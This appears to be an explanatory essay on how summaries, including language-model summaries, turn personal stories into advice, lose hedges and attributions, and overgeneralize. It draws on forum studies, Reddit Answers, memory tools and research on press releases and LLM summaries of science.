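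Direct advice can also offend the person who receives it. Linguists discuss this in terms of face, the self-image that someone wants to maintain in a conversation. Telling other adults what to do implies that they couldn't work it out themselves. *Internet advice* (Locher, 2013) describes counselors who gave clients general information about preventing HIV, which each client could treat as meant for somebody else. Readers of a story can likewise treat its advice as meant for somebody else. This reason for telling a story may not apply everywhere, since Locher also cites research suggesting that in Japan, Korea, China and some other countries, advice can be a sign of interest and solidarity.

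A story can also show why the writer is worth listening to. Rudolf von Rohr, Thurnherr and Locher list personal narratives among the ways people establish expertise in online health advice. Readers can see what the suggestion is based on when the writer says "I took magnesium for two weeks", but not when the writer says only "Try magnesium".

Readers usually recognize when a personal story is meant as advice. Harrison and Barlow (2009), in *Politeness strategies and advice-giving in an online arthritis workshop*, studied a program whose members posted weekly plans for things like diet and exercise and commented on each other's plans, often with stories. According to Harrison and Barlow, members could read these stories as advice because they expected feedback on their plans. In a chat about everyone's week, they might have read the same story only as news.

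Sillence's own study examined a month of messages in a breast cancer forum, in which 166 posts asked for advice. She counted 622 pieces of advice in the replies. Of these, 303 (49%) described personal experience, and only 133 (21%) were direct, with an imperative or "should". However, she counted any account of how the writer had dealt with the asker's situation as advice, so the 49% doesn't measure how many of the writers meant to recommend anything.

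The replies also depended on what people asked for. About a fifth of the requests were for people "in the same boat", and these drew more personal accounts. Women who asked about treatment often wanted to hear from someone who had been through it, and some asked for "any advice" but didn't want to be told what to do. But when people wondered whether they had breast cancer, nearly half of the advice they got was direct, typically to see a doctor. Members seem to have been blunt when one action was clearly right and to have told stories when the choice depended on the person.

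### Reporting a story that advises

When someone tells a personal story as advice, a summary can report that advice but shouldn't present it as the summary's own. If A was answering "What should I try?", then "One commenter suggested magnesium" is accurate. "Take magnesium" is still unfaithful, because A was making a suggestion to one person who had asked, based on two weeks without coffee.

The summary's verb also matters, because someone who tells a story instead of giving an instruction leaves the listener free to ignore it. "Suggested" or "offered as something that had worked for them" therefore fits better than "urged" or "says you should".

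A summary could easily misrepresent one post in Sillence's forum. The writer had breast removal and reconstruction in the same operation and was delighted with the result. She called it "the right decision for me" and told the reader to take her time and not feel rushed. She also mentioned that looking at pictures of the surgeon's earlier work had helped her. Summarizing the post as "One member recommends immediate reconstruction" would make her sound like an advocate, when her only explicit advice was not to hurry. Her remark about the pictures is probably an indirect suggestion, and a much easier one for another patient to follow.

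The opposite mistake is to leave out the advice. "One commenter took medication, used tools from therapy and talked to people on Reddit" includes every event in the depressed parent's story, but it omits that the commenter was answering someone who wanted help, so the advice is lost. Including the question largely fixes this: "Asked about parenting with a history of depression, one commenter said that they had taken their medication throughout." The reader can then make the same inference as the person who asked.

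A reader who sees only "Keep taking your medication" can't reconstruct the story behind it. So when it is unclear whether a story is meant as advice, it is safer to describe the story and include the question. A summary should still keep explicit advice, especially a warning such as C's "Ask a pharmacist first."

### A rule for deciding whether a story advises

The following steps settle most cases:

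1. Look for an explicit recommendation, such as "Ask a pharmacist first" or "I'd recommend magnesium." If the writer makes one, report it as advice, whatever the question was.
2. If there is none, find the question that the story answers. If the asker wanted to know what to do, and the story describes something that they could do and that went well, treat it as a suggestion.
3. Check whether the writer takes the suggestion back, for example with "I'm not telling anyone to do this." If so, report only the experience.
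4. If the question asked only for experiences or facts, or if nobody asked anything, report the experience.
5. Attribute any advice to the person who gave it, and don't make it stronger than they did.

Under this rule, A's comment counts as suggesting magnesium when it answers "What should I try?" but not when it answers "What happened to you?" or "Does magnesium have side effects?" B's "Did nothing for me" counts as a report in all three threads because B doesn't describe anything that went well.

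The rule does not settle the original thread, where the question was "How do you sleep better?" The word "you" could mean people in general, in which case the asker wants methods and A has suggested one. It could also mean the commenters themselves, in which case the asker wants to hear what they do and A has simply answered. A line such as "I'm desperate, I've been up since three" would suggest the first reading, but the thread has no such line. "One commenter recommends magnesium" is therefore a stronger claim than the thread supports. A summary can leave the matter as open as A did: "In reply to 'How do you sleep better?', one commenter wrote that they had slept better after two weeks of magnesium, and that they had also stopped drinking coffee."

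## The wording changes that lead from report to recommendation

Comment A is "I took magnesium for two weeks and slept better. I'd also stopped drinking coffee." Five small edits are enough to turn it into "Take magnesium to sleep better."

| Edit | Sentence after the edit | What a reader can no longer recover |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the caveat | "I took magnesium for two weeks and slept better." | That something else changed at the same time |
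| Drop the speaker | "Sleep was better after two weeks of magnesium." | Whose sleep it was, and that the sleeper is the one saying so |
| Move to the present tense | "Sleep is better after two weeks of magnesium." | Whether this happened once or happens regularly |
| Replace the case with a generic | "Magnesium improves sleep." | That one person tried it, for how long, and that nobody established the cause |
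| Replace the statement with an instruction | "Take magnesium to sleep better." | That the writer described something and did not recommend it |

A generic is a statement about a whole kind that gives no quantity, so a reader of "Magnesium improves sleep" cannot tell whether magnesium helps most people or a few.

The first four sentences are all descriptions, and only the last edit turns description into advice. But the earlier edits make the last one look natural. The leap is obvious in "I slept better on magnesium, but I'd also stopped drinking coffee, so take magnesium", while "Magnesium improves sleep, so take magnesium to sleep better" sounds almost like a repetition. The generic claim that magnesium improves sleep already contains two of the premises that the advice needs and that are missing from A, namely that magnesium causes the improvement and that it works for other people.

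A model can make only some of these edits, and in any order. It can write an instruction without first writing a general claim. It can also add advice while keeping the rest of the account, as in "Try magnesium, which one commenter took before sleeping better, though they had also given up coffee." Readers can still judge the evidence from that sentence, but the commenter did not tell anyone to try magnesium.

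Researchers have measured only some of these edits on personal accounts. Figures from Reddit cover the loss of "I" and of the past tense, and those for hedges are mixed. The evidence on lost attribution comes from business emails and constructed conversations, and the evidence on generics comes from summaries of research findings. Researchers have counted added advice mainly in summaries of research.

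### Dropping the caveat

A's remark about coffee weakens the case for magnesium much as a hedge would. Hedges are easier to find in a text than remarks like this one, and the available measurements concern hedges.

The most detailed measurements come from hospitals, where a doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but start treatment immediately for "pneumonia". *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents, including parts of discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program found 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and the words that show how certain the doctor was, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". The researchers sorted these into five levels: certainly absent, probably present, possibly present, undetermined, and mentioned only as something to check for.

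Three models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then summarized each document for a colleague taking over the patient, and separately rewrote it in plain language for the patient. *S* is the set of pairs in the source, and *S*₊ is the subset whose finding still appears in the output. The share of findings retained is |*S*₊| / |*S*|, and the other four measures are shares of *S*₊. The ranges below cover all three models and both tasks.

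| Measure | Plain instruction | Instruction to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding retained | 33–55% | 37–68% |
| Same level of certainty | 34–46% | 43–63% |
| Turned into a definite statement | 38–45% | 24–40% |
| Moved partway toward certainty | 4–6% | 4–5% |
| Made less certain than the source | 1–2% | 1–2% |

With a plain instruction, the models turned about two in five surviving findings into definite statements and almost never made one more doubtful. Random errors would not be so lopsided. Misreading the hedges alone does not explain the pattern either, since Gemini identified the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time when Du and colleagues showed it 500 of the pairs one at a time. All three models preserved the level less often when writing for patients than when writing for colleagues, although patients are less able to notice a missing "possible".

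These overall rates combine hedged findings with firm denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which make up more than a third of the pairs. Two reviewers also judged that the program had extracted only 82% of a sample of pairs correctly. The direction of the errors is therefore more trustworthy than their exact size.

Video transcripts, like forum comments, read more like speech than like hospital notes. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small 2024 model summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese videos on medical topics, a genre that mixes treatment claims with personal testimonials. Conversational hedges such as "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that" became much rarer in the summaries. Formal hedges such as "in some cases" became slightly more common, but hedging still fell overall. Words expressing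 certainty also became rarer, so the summaries were more polished but not more emphatic.

The researchers had labeled 64 of these videos as misleading. A second model, asked to separate misleading videos from sound ones, missed one of the 64 when given full transcripts and 32 when given summaries. Some of this difference probably arose because the summaries made the model more likely to label any video sound, since it also correctly identified eight of the ten sound videos from summaries, compared with four from transcripts. Even so, the summaries had lost or changed something that helped the model identify misleading videos.

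Results on hedging are mixed for personal accounts. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that retrieves comments from across Reddit and combines them into one answer. It asked the system 10,000 questions, three times each, taken from posts in 20 communities where people seek advice or support. For 1,000 of the questions, it also compared the wording of the answers with that of the comments they quoted, and found hedging 17% more common in the answers. The commenters' own doubts may still have been lost. For example, "Magnesium may help" contains a hedge that A never used and leaves out the coffee.

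### Dropping the speaker

Reddit Answers rarely uses first-person singular pronouns such as "I", which made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the words in the answers. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the system turns lived experience into "the voice of generalized advice".

Counting first-person pronouns can't show on its own whether a summary has turned an account into advice, because a summary can drop "I" and still keep the speaker. For example, "One commenter slept better after two weeks of magnesium" has no first-person pronoun. Bertsch, Neubig and Gormley (2022), in *He Said, She Said*, had annotators rewrite text-message conversations this way, keeping as much of the tone as possible. Laura's message that she needs a new printer, followed by an unhappy face, became "Laura is frustrated that she needs a new printer." The rewrite keeps the speaker and puts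 the emoticon into words. But naming people can introduce errors. When Bertsch and colleagues trained a model to rewrite messages without seeing the rest of the conversation, it had Hannah asking "John" for a phone number when she was writing to Amanda.

The Reddit audit does not distinguish answers that replaced "I" with "one user" from answers that left out the speaker entirely. Reddit Answers also links its quotations to the original comments, so readers can often find the speaker by clicking through. The 0.06% figure shows how thoroughly the system rewrites testimony, but it does not measure how often attribution is lost.

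Lost attribution is easier to see in chatbot memory software, which condenses conversations into short notes that the chatbot consults later, when the original words may be gone. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) coined "factwashing" for a rewrite that keeps a claim but removes its epistemic status. In one example, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" becomes "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026," so the reader can't tell that the promotion was hearsay.

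To find out how common this is, Kwon used a model to extract 1,415 notes from the energy company Enron's published emails, choosing threads in which people quoted or forwarded someone else. Kwon then labeled a sample without seeing an automatic checker's results. Of 94 usable notes, 29 would have misled a later reader. Only 2 of those 29 (7%) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope. The other 27 contained something wrong, invented or merely inferred. In a separate set of conversations constructed to contain hearsay, 11 of the 20 misleading notes (55%) had lost one of those four elements.

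Both percentages are shares of the bad notes, so they do not mean that 55% of everything stored from hearsay lost its standing. Kwon was also the only labeler, and gave the same label to 28 of the 40 notes she or he judged twice. Still, the two sets differ enough to suggest that the typical error depends on the text, with invention the main danger when people state business facts and lost standing the main danger when they pass on what they have heard.

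A forum thread resembles the hearsay more than the emails, but A is a witness, so the comment contains no "someone said" for a model to delete. To keep the attribution, the model has to add words that A did not write, such as "one commenter". The rate for threads could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for hearsay.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researcher, shows that rewriting, not storage, removes the hedge. Kwon gave hedged remarks to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which turn conversation into standalone facts. Both turned the remarks into flat statements every time, while a store that saved the original words never did. Both products used the same model for the rewriting, so another model might keep the hedge more often.

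Such losses are easy to overlook because the main claim survives. Kwon asked two Claude models whether stored notes would mislead a later reader. Of 20 notes that the human labeler had flagged, Haiku 4.5 caught 6 and Sonnet 5 caught 10. When the models passed a bad note, they typically explained that it preserved the core fact. Word lists miss hedges and attributions for a different reason, which is that there are so many ways to phrase them. Kwon's list found 94% of the negations that expert annotators had marked in other texts, but only 66% of the hedges and 49% of the attributions, so any count of hedging words is probably too low.

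### From one past case to a general rule

Words that focus on the past fell from 2.7% of the text in the Reddit comments to 0.9% in the answers. This count is also imperfect, since "One commenter reports sleeping better" faithfully reports a past event with its main verb in the present tense. The change of tense matters more when the answer no longer mentions the speaker. "Sleep is better after two weeks of magnesium" could describe one patient or state a rule about everyone. English uses the simple present for regularities, so if no patient is mentioned, most readers will probably take the sentence as a rule.

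"Magnesium improves sleep" removes the ambiguity but adds the claim that magnesium causes better sleep. In the earlier sentences, better sleep only came after magnesium.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how much difference such wording makes. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote each as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). The participants, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people, and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also generated 50 sets of ratings each.

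Across all groups, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generics on how widely they applied, and the hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. The past tense raised credibility slightly, by 0.05 points, while hedging lowered it by 0.14. Writers therefore have little reason to change "reduced" to "reduce" out of worry that the past tense will sound weaker.

Psychologists rated the same generics 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce" with a particular group of patients in mind, while a model treats it as a claim about nearly everyone.

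How a model rates sentences doesn't show how it writes, but Peters and colleagues also asked people and models which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Only 6% of the people chose the generic, while 64% chose "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and in one reply it explained that this wording was the easiest for non-experts "to interpret and use". Like most of the people, DeepSeek usually chose "This study suggests" (56% of the time), so not all models prefer generics.

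ChatGPT-5's reason is fair if many careful studies support the generic claim, but it is a poor reason to generalize from comment A. Every sentence in this experiment reported a study of a group, so participants never compared "One commenter slept better" with "Magnesium improves sleep". Generalizing from a single case goes further than any of the generalizations they judged.

### From statement to instruction

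In *Few-Shot Learning for Opinion Summarization*, Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2020) observed that first-person sentences in product reviews tend to convey the writer's experience ("I bought this as a gift for my husband"), while second-person sentences commonly convey recommendations ("Please do yourself a favor and avoid this product").

Second-person wording tends to signal a recommendation, but it is not a reliable test. Another of their second-person examples, "You get what you pay for", recommends nothing in particular. "Take magnesium to sleep better" has no pronoun, so a program that counts pronouns would not detect that it addresses the reader.

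The researchers measured how formal a text was by its pronouns. The Amazon reviews were 49% first person and 7% second person, while the summaries people wrote for the project were 0% first person and 2% second person. The writers had been told to be formal and not to make the summary look like a review, which explains much of the difference. Those who followed these instructions wrote descriptions such as "These shoes run true to size" rather than replacing "I" with "you". Such descriptions drop the speaker and generalize but don't give advice, so removing the first person does not by itself turn a report into a recommendation.

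The researchers' own system went further in one example. It summarized reviews of running shoes and ended by telling buyers to "make sure to order a half size larger than normal." One reviewer had written that she usually wore a women's 10, had "ordered a 10.5" and liked the fit. The system seems to have turned her purchase into an instruction to every buyer, though the paper prints only excerpts from the reviews, so another reviewer may have given the same advice. The summary also says the shoes fit true to size, which makes the instruction puzzling.

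Goyal and colleagues titled part of their discussion "Synthesis Turns Testimony into Advice". They measured the loss of "I" and of the past tense, which makes an instruction look natural, but they did not count how often an answer recommended something that no commenter had recommended.

### Merging many accounts

A summary of a thread has to combine several comments. Suppose a model condenses A, B and C into "Commenters say magnesium helps with sleep, though it can upset the stomach." The plural "Commenters" is wrong, since only A slept better. A reader also can't tell this thread from one in which 90 of 100 people slept better, because the same sentence would fit both.

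The summary leaves out B's "Did nothing for me," and the generic claim "Magnesium improves sleep" makes this omission easy. B's comment would contradict "Magnesium always improves sleep," but it doesn't directly refute the generic claim, which allows exceptions, just as a three-legged dog doesn't make "Dogs have four legs" false.

C advised asking a pharmacist *first*, which makes that conversation a condition of trying magnesium. The merged sentence mentions C's stomach ache but omits the condition. A summary that ended "You may also wish to consult a pharmacist" would mention the pharmacist but make the consultation optional.

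People also leave out dissent, especially when asked for the general view. Bražinskas and colleagues told their summary writers to reflect the opinions reviewers shared. In one set of eight Yelp reviews, six customers complained about a medical supply company and two praised it, one of them naming an employee who had helped with difficult paperwork. The human-written summary describes poor customer service and mentions no satisfied customers. The system's summary also leaves them out and ends, "Do not recommend this company to anyone." A couple of reviewers had warned others away, so the advice was not new, but the summary no longer shows that the advice came from individual customers or that two others would have disagreed.

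*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) calls the merging of varied opinions into a single sentiment the "opinion smoothing problem". Language models still had this problem in 2025. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two public questions and asked the participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented people who thought they held a minority view less well than everyone else. The participants gave opinions rather than accounts of what had happened to them, so the result suggests what might happen to B but doesn't measure it.

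The Reddit audit, which does concern personal accounts, shows that much of the narrowing happens before the system writes anything. Within a thread, the typical comment that Reddit Answers used had a higher score from other users than about 90% of the comments. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those used. After allowing for length, Goyal and colleagues also found that a comment one standard deviation higher in experiential language, such as "I" and the past tense, had 21% lower odds of selection. A comment one standard deviation higher in words like "should" and "must" had 7% higher odds.

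Other users' votes explain only part of the preference against experiential comments. Comments that answer the question more directly may also contain less autobiography, and an observational study can't fully separate the two. Either way, the comments that reach the model contain less testimony and somewhat more advice than the threads they came from. Longer comments also had better odds, which puts B's four-word account of magnesium at a disadvantage.

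## How often summaries add advice: studies of research reporting

No study appears to have counted how often language models add advice when they summarize personal accounts. The Reddit audit by Goyal and colleagues measured wording, not recommendations. Researchers have also checked summaries of what patients and doctors said aloud. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports that human-written summaries of patients' conversations were clearly more correct than AI-generated ones. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes an error that resembles added advice. Several times, a doctor on the phone said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary stated that the patient had received it.

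The closest counts of how often summaries add advice come from summaries of scientific papers. A paper reports what happened to the people in a study, much as a personal account reports what happened to its writer. Papers don't always make recommendations, so researchers can check whether a summary recommends something that the paper only describes.

### Three ways to broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025. They took 200 abstracts from leading journals, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from broader ones such as *Nature*. They then looked for three kinds of change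 between a text and its summary:

- A statement about particular people, or a stated share of them, becomes a generic such as "parental warmth is protective."
- A past result becomes a present-tense claim. In one abstract, caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
- A description becomes a recommendation. "OCD patients benefit from CBT" (a talking therapy) might become "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients."

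Only the last of these changes is added advice. The other two make a finding sound as if it applies more widely.

The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases when summarizing the 100 medical abstracts. This range counts generics and present-tense generalizations as well as recommendations, so it is not a rate of added advice. Twenty of the abstracts already contained at least one of the three. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o for summaries, 65 of the 100 summaries did. The difference, 45, is the model's score, a net figure from 48 summaries that were broader than their abstracts and 3 that were narrower.

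Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether claims went beyond the wording of the original, not whether the broader claims were true, so the range is not an error rate either. Utrecht University's news item about the work, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, nevertheless describes "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

We also can't treat 73% as an upper limit on added advice. The researchers published a breakdown for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that became broader overall equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. This is probably because generics and recommendations are themselves in the present tense, so any text with either one already counts as containing a present-tense generalization. If an abstract already has a present-tense conclusion, its summary can add a recommendation without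 changing the headline figure.

### How many summaries added or lost advice

The breakdown covers only the four older models. Each row below describes summaries of the same 200 abstracts.

| Prompt | Model | Advice added | Advice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 (1.5%) | 4 (2%) |
| Simple | GPT-4 Turbo | 5 (2.5%) | 7 (3.5%) |
| Simple | LLaMA 2 70B | 5 (2.5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Simple | Claude 2 | 6 (3%) | 9 (4.5%) |
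| Step by step | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 (1.5%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Step by step | GPT-4 Turbo | 1 (0.5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 (3.5%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Accuracy | GPT-4 Turbo | 10 (5%) | 8 (4%) |

(In the draft that Peters and Chin-Yee posted before publication, the asterisks that mark over- and undergeneralization are the wrong way round for the simple prompt. The row names are right in both versions.)

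With the simple prompt, 19 of 800 summaries added advice and 30 dropped advice that was in the original. The same models turned a more limited statement into a generic one 148 times. So they often made findings sound more general but rarely added recommendations, which is evidence against the view that models always drift toward advice.

The percentages probably understate the losses. A model can lose advice only from an abstract that contains some, and the published tables don't show how many of the 200 did. If 40 did, LLaMA 2 would have lost the advice from 10 of those 40, or 25%, and added advice to 5 of the other 160, or about 3%.

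For the six newer models, the paper gives only the combined totals. Two of its three printed examples of added advice come from newer models, so these models add advice at least sometimes. The researchers have posted their labeled conclusions online, so someone should be able to count the added advice separately.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full study with the models of 2026. Peters and colleagues returned to the subject that year, but they had models judge single sentences rather than write summaries. The closest thing to a rerun is in a footnote to *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch's critical essay on the original paper. Grawitch used the three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that one article is far too few to show that the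 problem has gone away, but the 2025 figures may well not describe current models.

### A borderline recommendation

The three printed examples are all milder than "Take magnesium to sleep better." In one abstract, the scientists wrote that their results were relevant to clinical practice, "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach. In another, the scientists wrote that their findings had "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that communicators should consider more formal designs. In both cases the scientists had already implied an action and the models stated it outright, which is a much smaller change than turning comment A into an instruction.

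The remaining example is about an operation that sends blood through the deep veins of the leg, for patients whose arteries surgeons can't repair in the usual ways. The scientists reported that the operation "was safe and could be performed successfully" in these patients. DeepSeek wrote that it "is a safe and effective treatment option" for them. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as a change from description to recommendation.

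There is a case for their decision, since a doctor reading the summary would probably offer a treatment that is safe and effective if the patient had no conventional alternative. But an option is only something one may choose, so DeepSeek's sentence is arguably still a description, though an encouraging one. The word "effective" may be a more serious fault, since surgeons can perform an operation successfully without the patient getting better.

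The same paper quotes LLaMA 3.3 calling the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option", this time to illustrate generics. A sentence can be both a generic and a recommendation, but the two labels show how much depends on the labeler's judgment. Two experts labeled the texts, and a third person checked 100 of them without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95, but the paper doesn't report a separate figure for recommendations, which are surely harder to identify than a change of tense. The simple prompt led to only 19 cases of added advice, so reclassifying five would cut the rate by about a quarter.

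### What happened when the prompt asked for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. In the simple prompt, they only asked for a summary. In the step-by-step prompt, they told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. In the accuracy prompt, they told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, but the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a broadened conclusion. The table shows the net increase for the six models that received both the simple and accuracy prompts, again on 100 medical abstracts.

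| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the one model on which the prompt did not backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they did not test this explanation. A simpler possibility is that the word "inaccuracies" is too vague. "Magnesium improves sleep" may be true, so a model told to avoid inaccuracies has no clear reason to leave it out.

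Added advice also became more common with the accuracy prompt, rising from 8 cases in 400 summaries to 17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo combined. Lost advice rose only from 11 cases to 13, making this the only condition in which additions outnumbered losses. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the change, but the results don't suggest that asking for accuracy keeps advice out.

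A different setting had a large effect in the other direction. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. If the model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / ∑ⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broadened conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. This suggests that the cautious wording was often the model's most likely choice and that random selection produced the broader wording. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model would continue "The treatment" with "was" 60% of the time and with the broader "is" 40% of the time. At 0.7, "is" falls to about 36%, and at 0 the model never writes it, because it always picks the most likely token. If "is" had been the more likely word, a temperature of 0 would have made the summary worse. The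 76% figure also combines all three kinds of change. Most people can't use the finding, because chatbot websites generally don't let them set the temperature.

The intended reader may also affect whether a summary adds advice. In *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), three older models rewrote 115 abstracts of medical trials in plain language, and two senior medical students checked the results. One abstract described morphine injections into the knee as "possibly a better option" than steroids for osteoarthritis, because of fewer side effects. GPT-4 relayed this and then added that if "granny or grandpa" has pain from osteoarthritis, a morphine injection "could help them better." The student who checked it said the information was "technically true" but objected that this was not good advice.

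Joseph and colleagues found at least one non-factual addition in 31% of GPT-4's summaries, 38% of Llama-2's, and only 7% of Alpaca's. These figures cover every kind of false or unsupported addition, not just advice. Alpaca mostly deleted words from the abstract instead of rephrasing it, so its summaries were harder to read. A model has to add something when it explains a trial to a patient's family, and the morphine sentence is an example of how that explanation can turn into a suggestion about the reader's grandmother.

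### Experts' summaries and the choice of baseline

To check whether people also broaden conclusions when they summarize research, Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries contained broadened conclusions significantly more often than the articles did, but the experts' summaries did not. The odds of a broadened conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

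An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the odds of a broadened conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the difference in how often it happens can be much smaller. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broadened conclusion, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.2, which corresponds to about 76% of the models' summaries, less than twice the experts' share. The odds ratio also varied widely between models. Calculated from the published coefficients, it was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo with the temperature set to 0.7 and about 29 for DeepSeek.

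This is the fairest comparison available between models and people, because both summarized the same articles. But the human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have broadened the findings much more. The comparison also combines all three kinds of change, so we don't know whether the specialists added advice less often than the models.

Grawitch objects that an abstract is a strangely strict standard for judging summaries. Scientists keep abstracts short and defensible and save the broader meaning of their results for the discussion section. Readers expect some of that interpretation in a summary, so "the intervention reduces anxiety" may be an ordinary inference from "participants reported lower anxiety after the intervention" rather than an exaggeration.

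This is a reasonable objection to counting every change of tense as a fault, but it is less convincing for the full articles, which include their discussion sections. The models' summaries had 6.7 times the odds of a broadened conclusion compared with the articles. Abstracts are also probably not always the most cautiously worded part of a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used one model to judge how strongly papers expressed their main result. In some fields, the result usually came across as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A model that sees only the abstract may therefore start from the most strongly worded version.

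The objection is weakest for recommendations, which also depend on costs, risks and alternatives. The scientists may have left that judgment out on purpose.

### How often press officers and journalists add advice

People turned research into advice long before chatbots did. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories. They rated each text by the strongest advice it contained.

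| Level | Example from the press releases and papers | Magnesium equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | | "One commenter slept better after taking magnesium." |
| Implicit advice | "mid-late childhood may be the best bet for childhood obesity prevention" | "Magnesium may be the best bet for better sleep." |
| Explicit advice, but not to the public | "pulse oximetry screening should be incorporated into everyday clinical practice" | "Doctors should suggest magnesium to poor sleepers." |
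| Explicit advice to the public | "children who are thirsty should be encouraged to drink water" | "Take magnesium to sleep better." |

Implicit advice is a broad category. *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (2018), which uses the same scale, gives the example "Drinking wine is harmful because it causes cancer", since the sentence implies that people should stop drinking it. By that standard, "Magnesium improves sleep" is arguably implicit advice too.

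In 213 of the 462 cases, the paper, the press release or a news story contained advice. In 85 of those 213 (40%), the release gave more direct or explicit advice than the paper. The other 249 cases contained no advice, so releases went beyond the paper's advice in 18% of all cases.

When the press release had gone beyond the paper, 58% of the news stories did so too, compared with 17% when it had not. Journalists often work from press releases, so copying is the obvious explanation, though these figures don't prove it. A model that faithfully summarized one of those stories would pass on advice that the scientists never published, so its summary would contain added advice when compared with the paper but not with the news story. The universities seem to have gained little, since 59% of the releases with stronger advice led to news coverage, not significantly more than the 52% for the others.

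*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis with press releases from scientific journals. Of the 247 releases, 56 (23%) contained stronger advice than the paper. News stories went beyond the paper 46% of the time when the release did and 25% of the time when it did not, a weaker link than in the earlier study.

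The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news stories disappeared in a later replication. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015, using a shorter scale without the implicit level. Of the releases where advice appeared somewhere, 51% had added or strengthened it. But news stories went beyond the paper 49% of the time when the release had done so and 60% of the time when it had not, a difference that chance could explain. The parallel result for claims about causes held up well in the same study.

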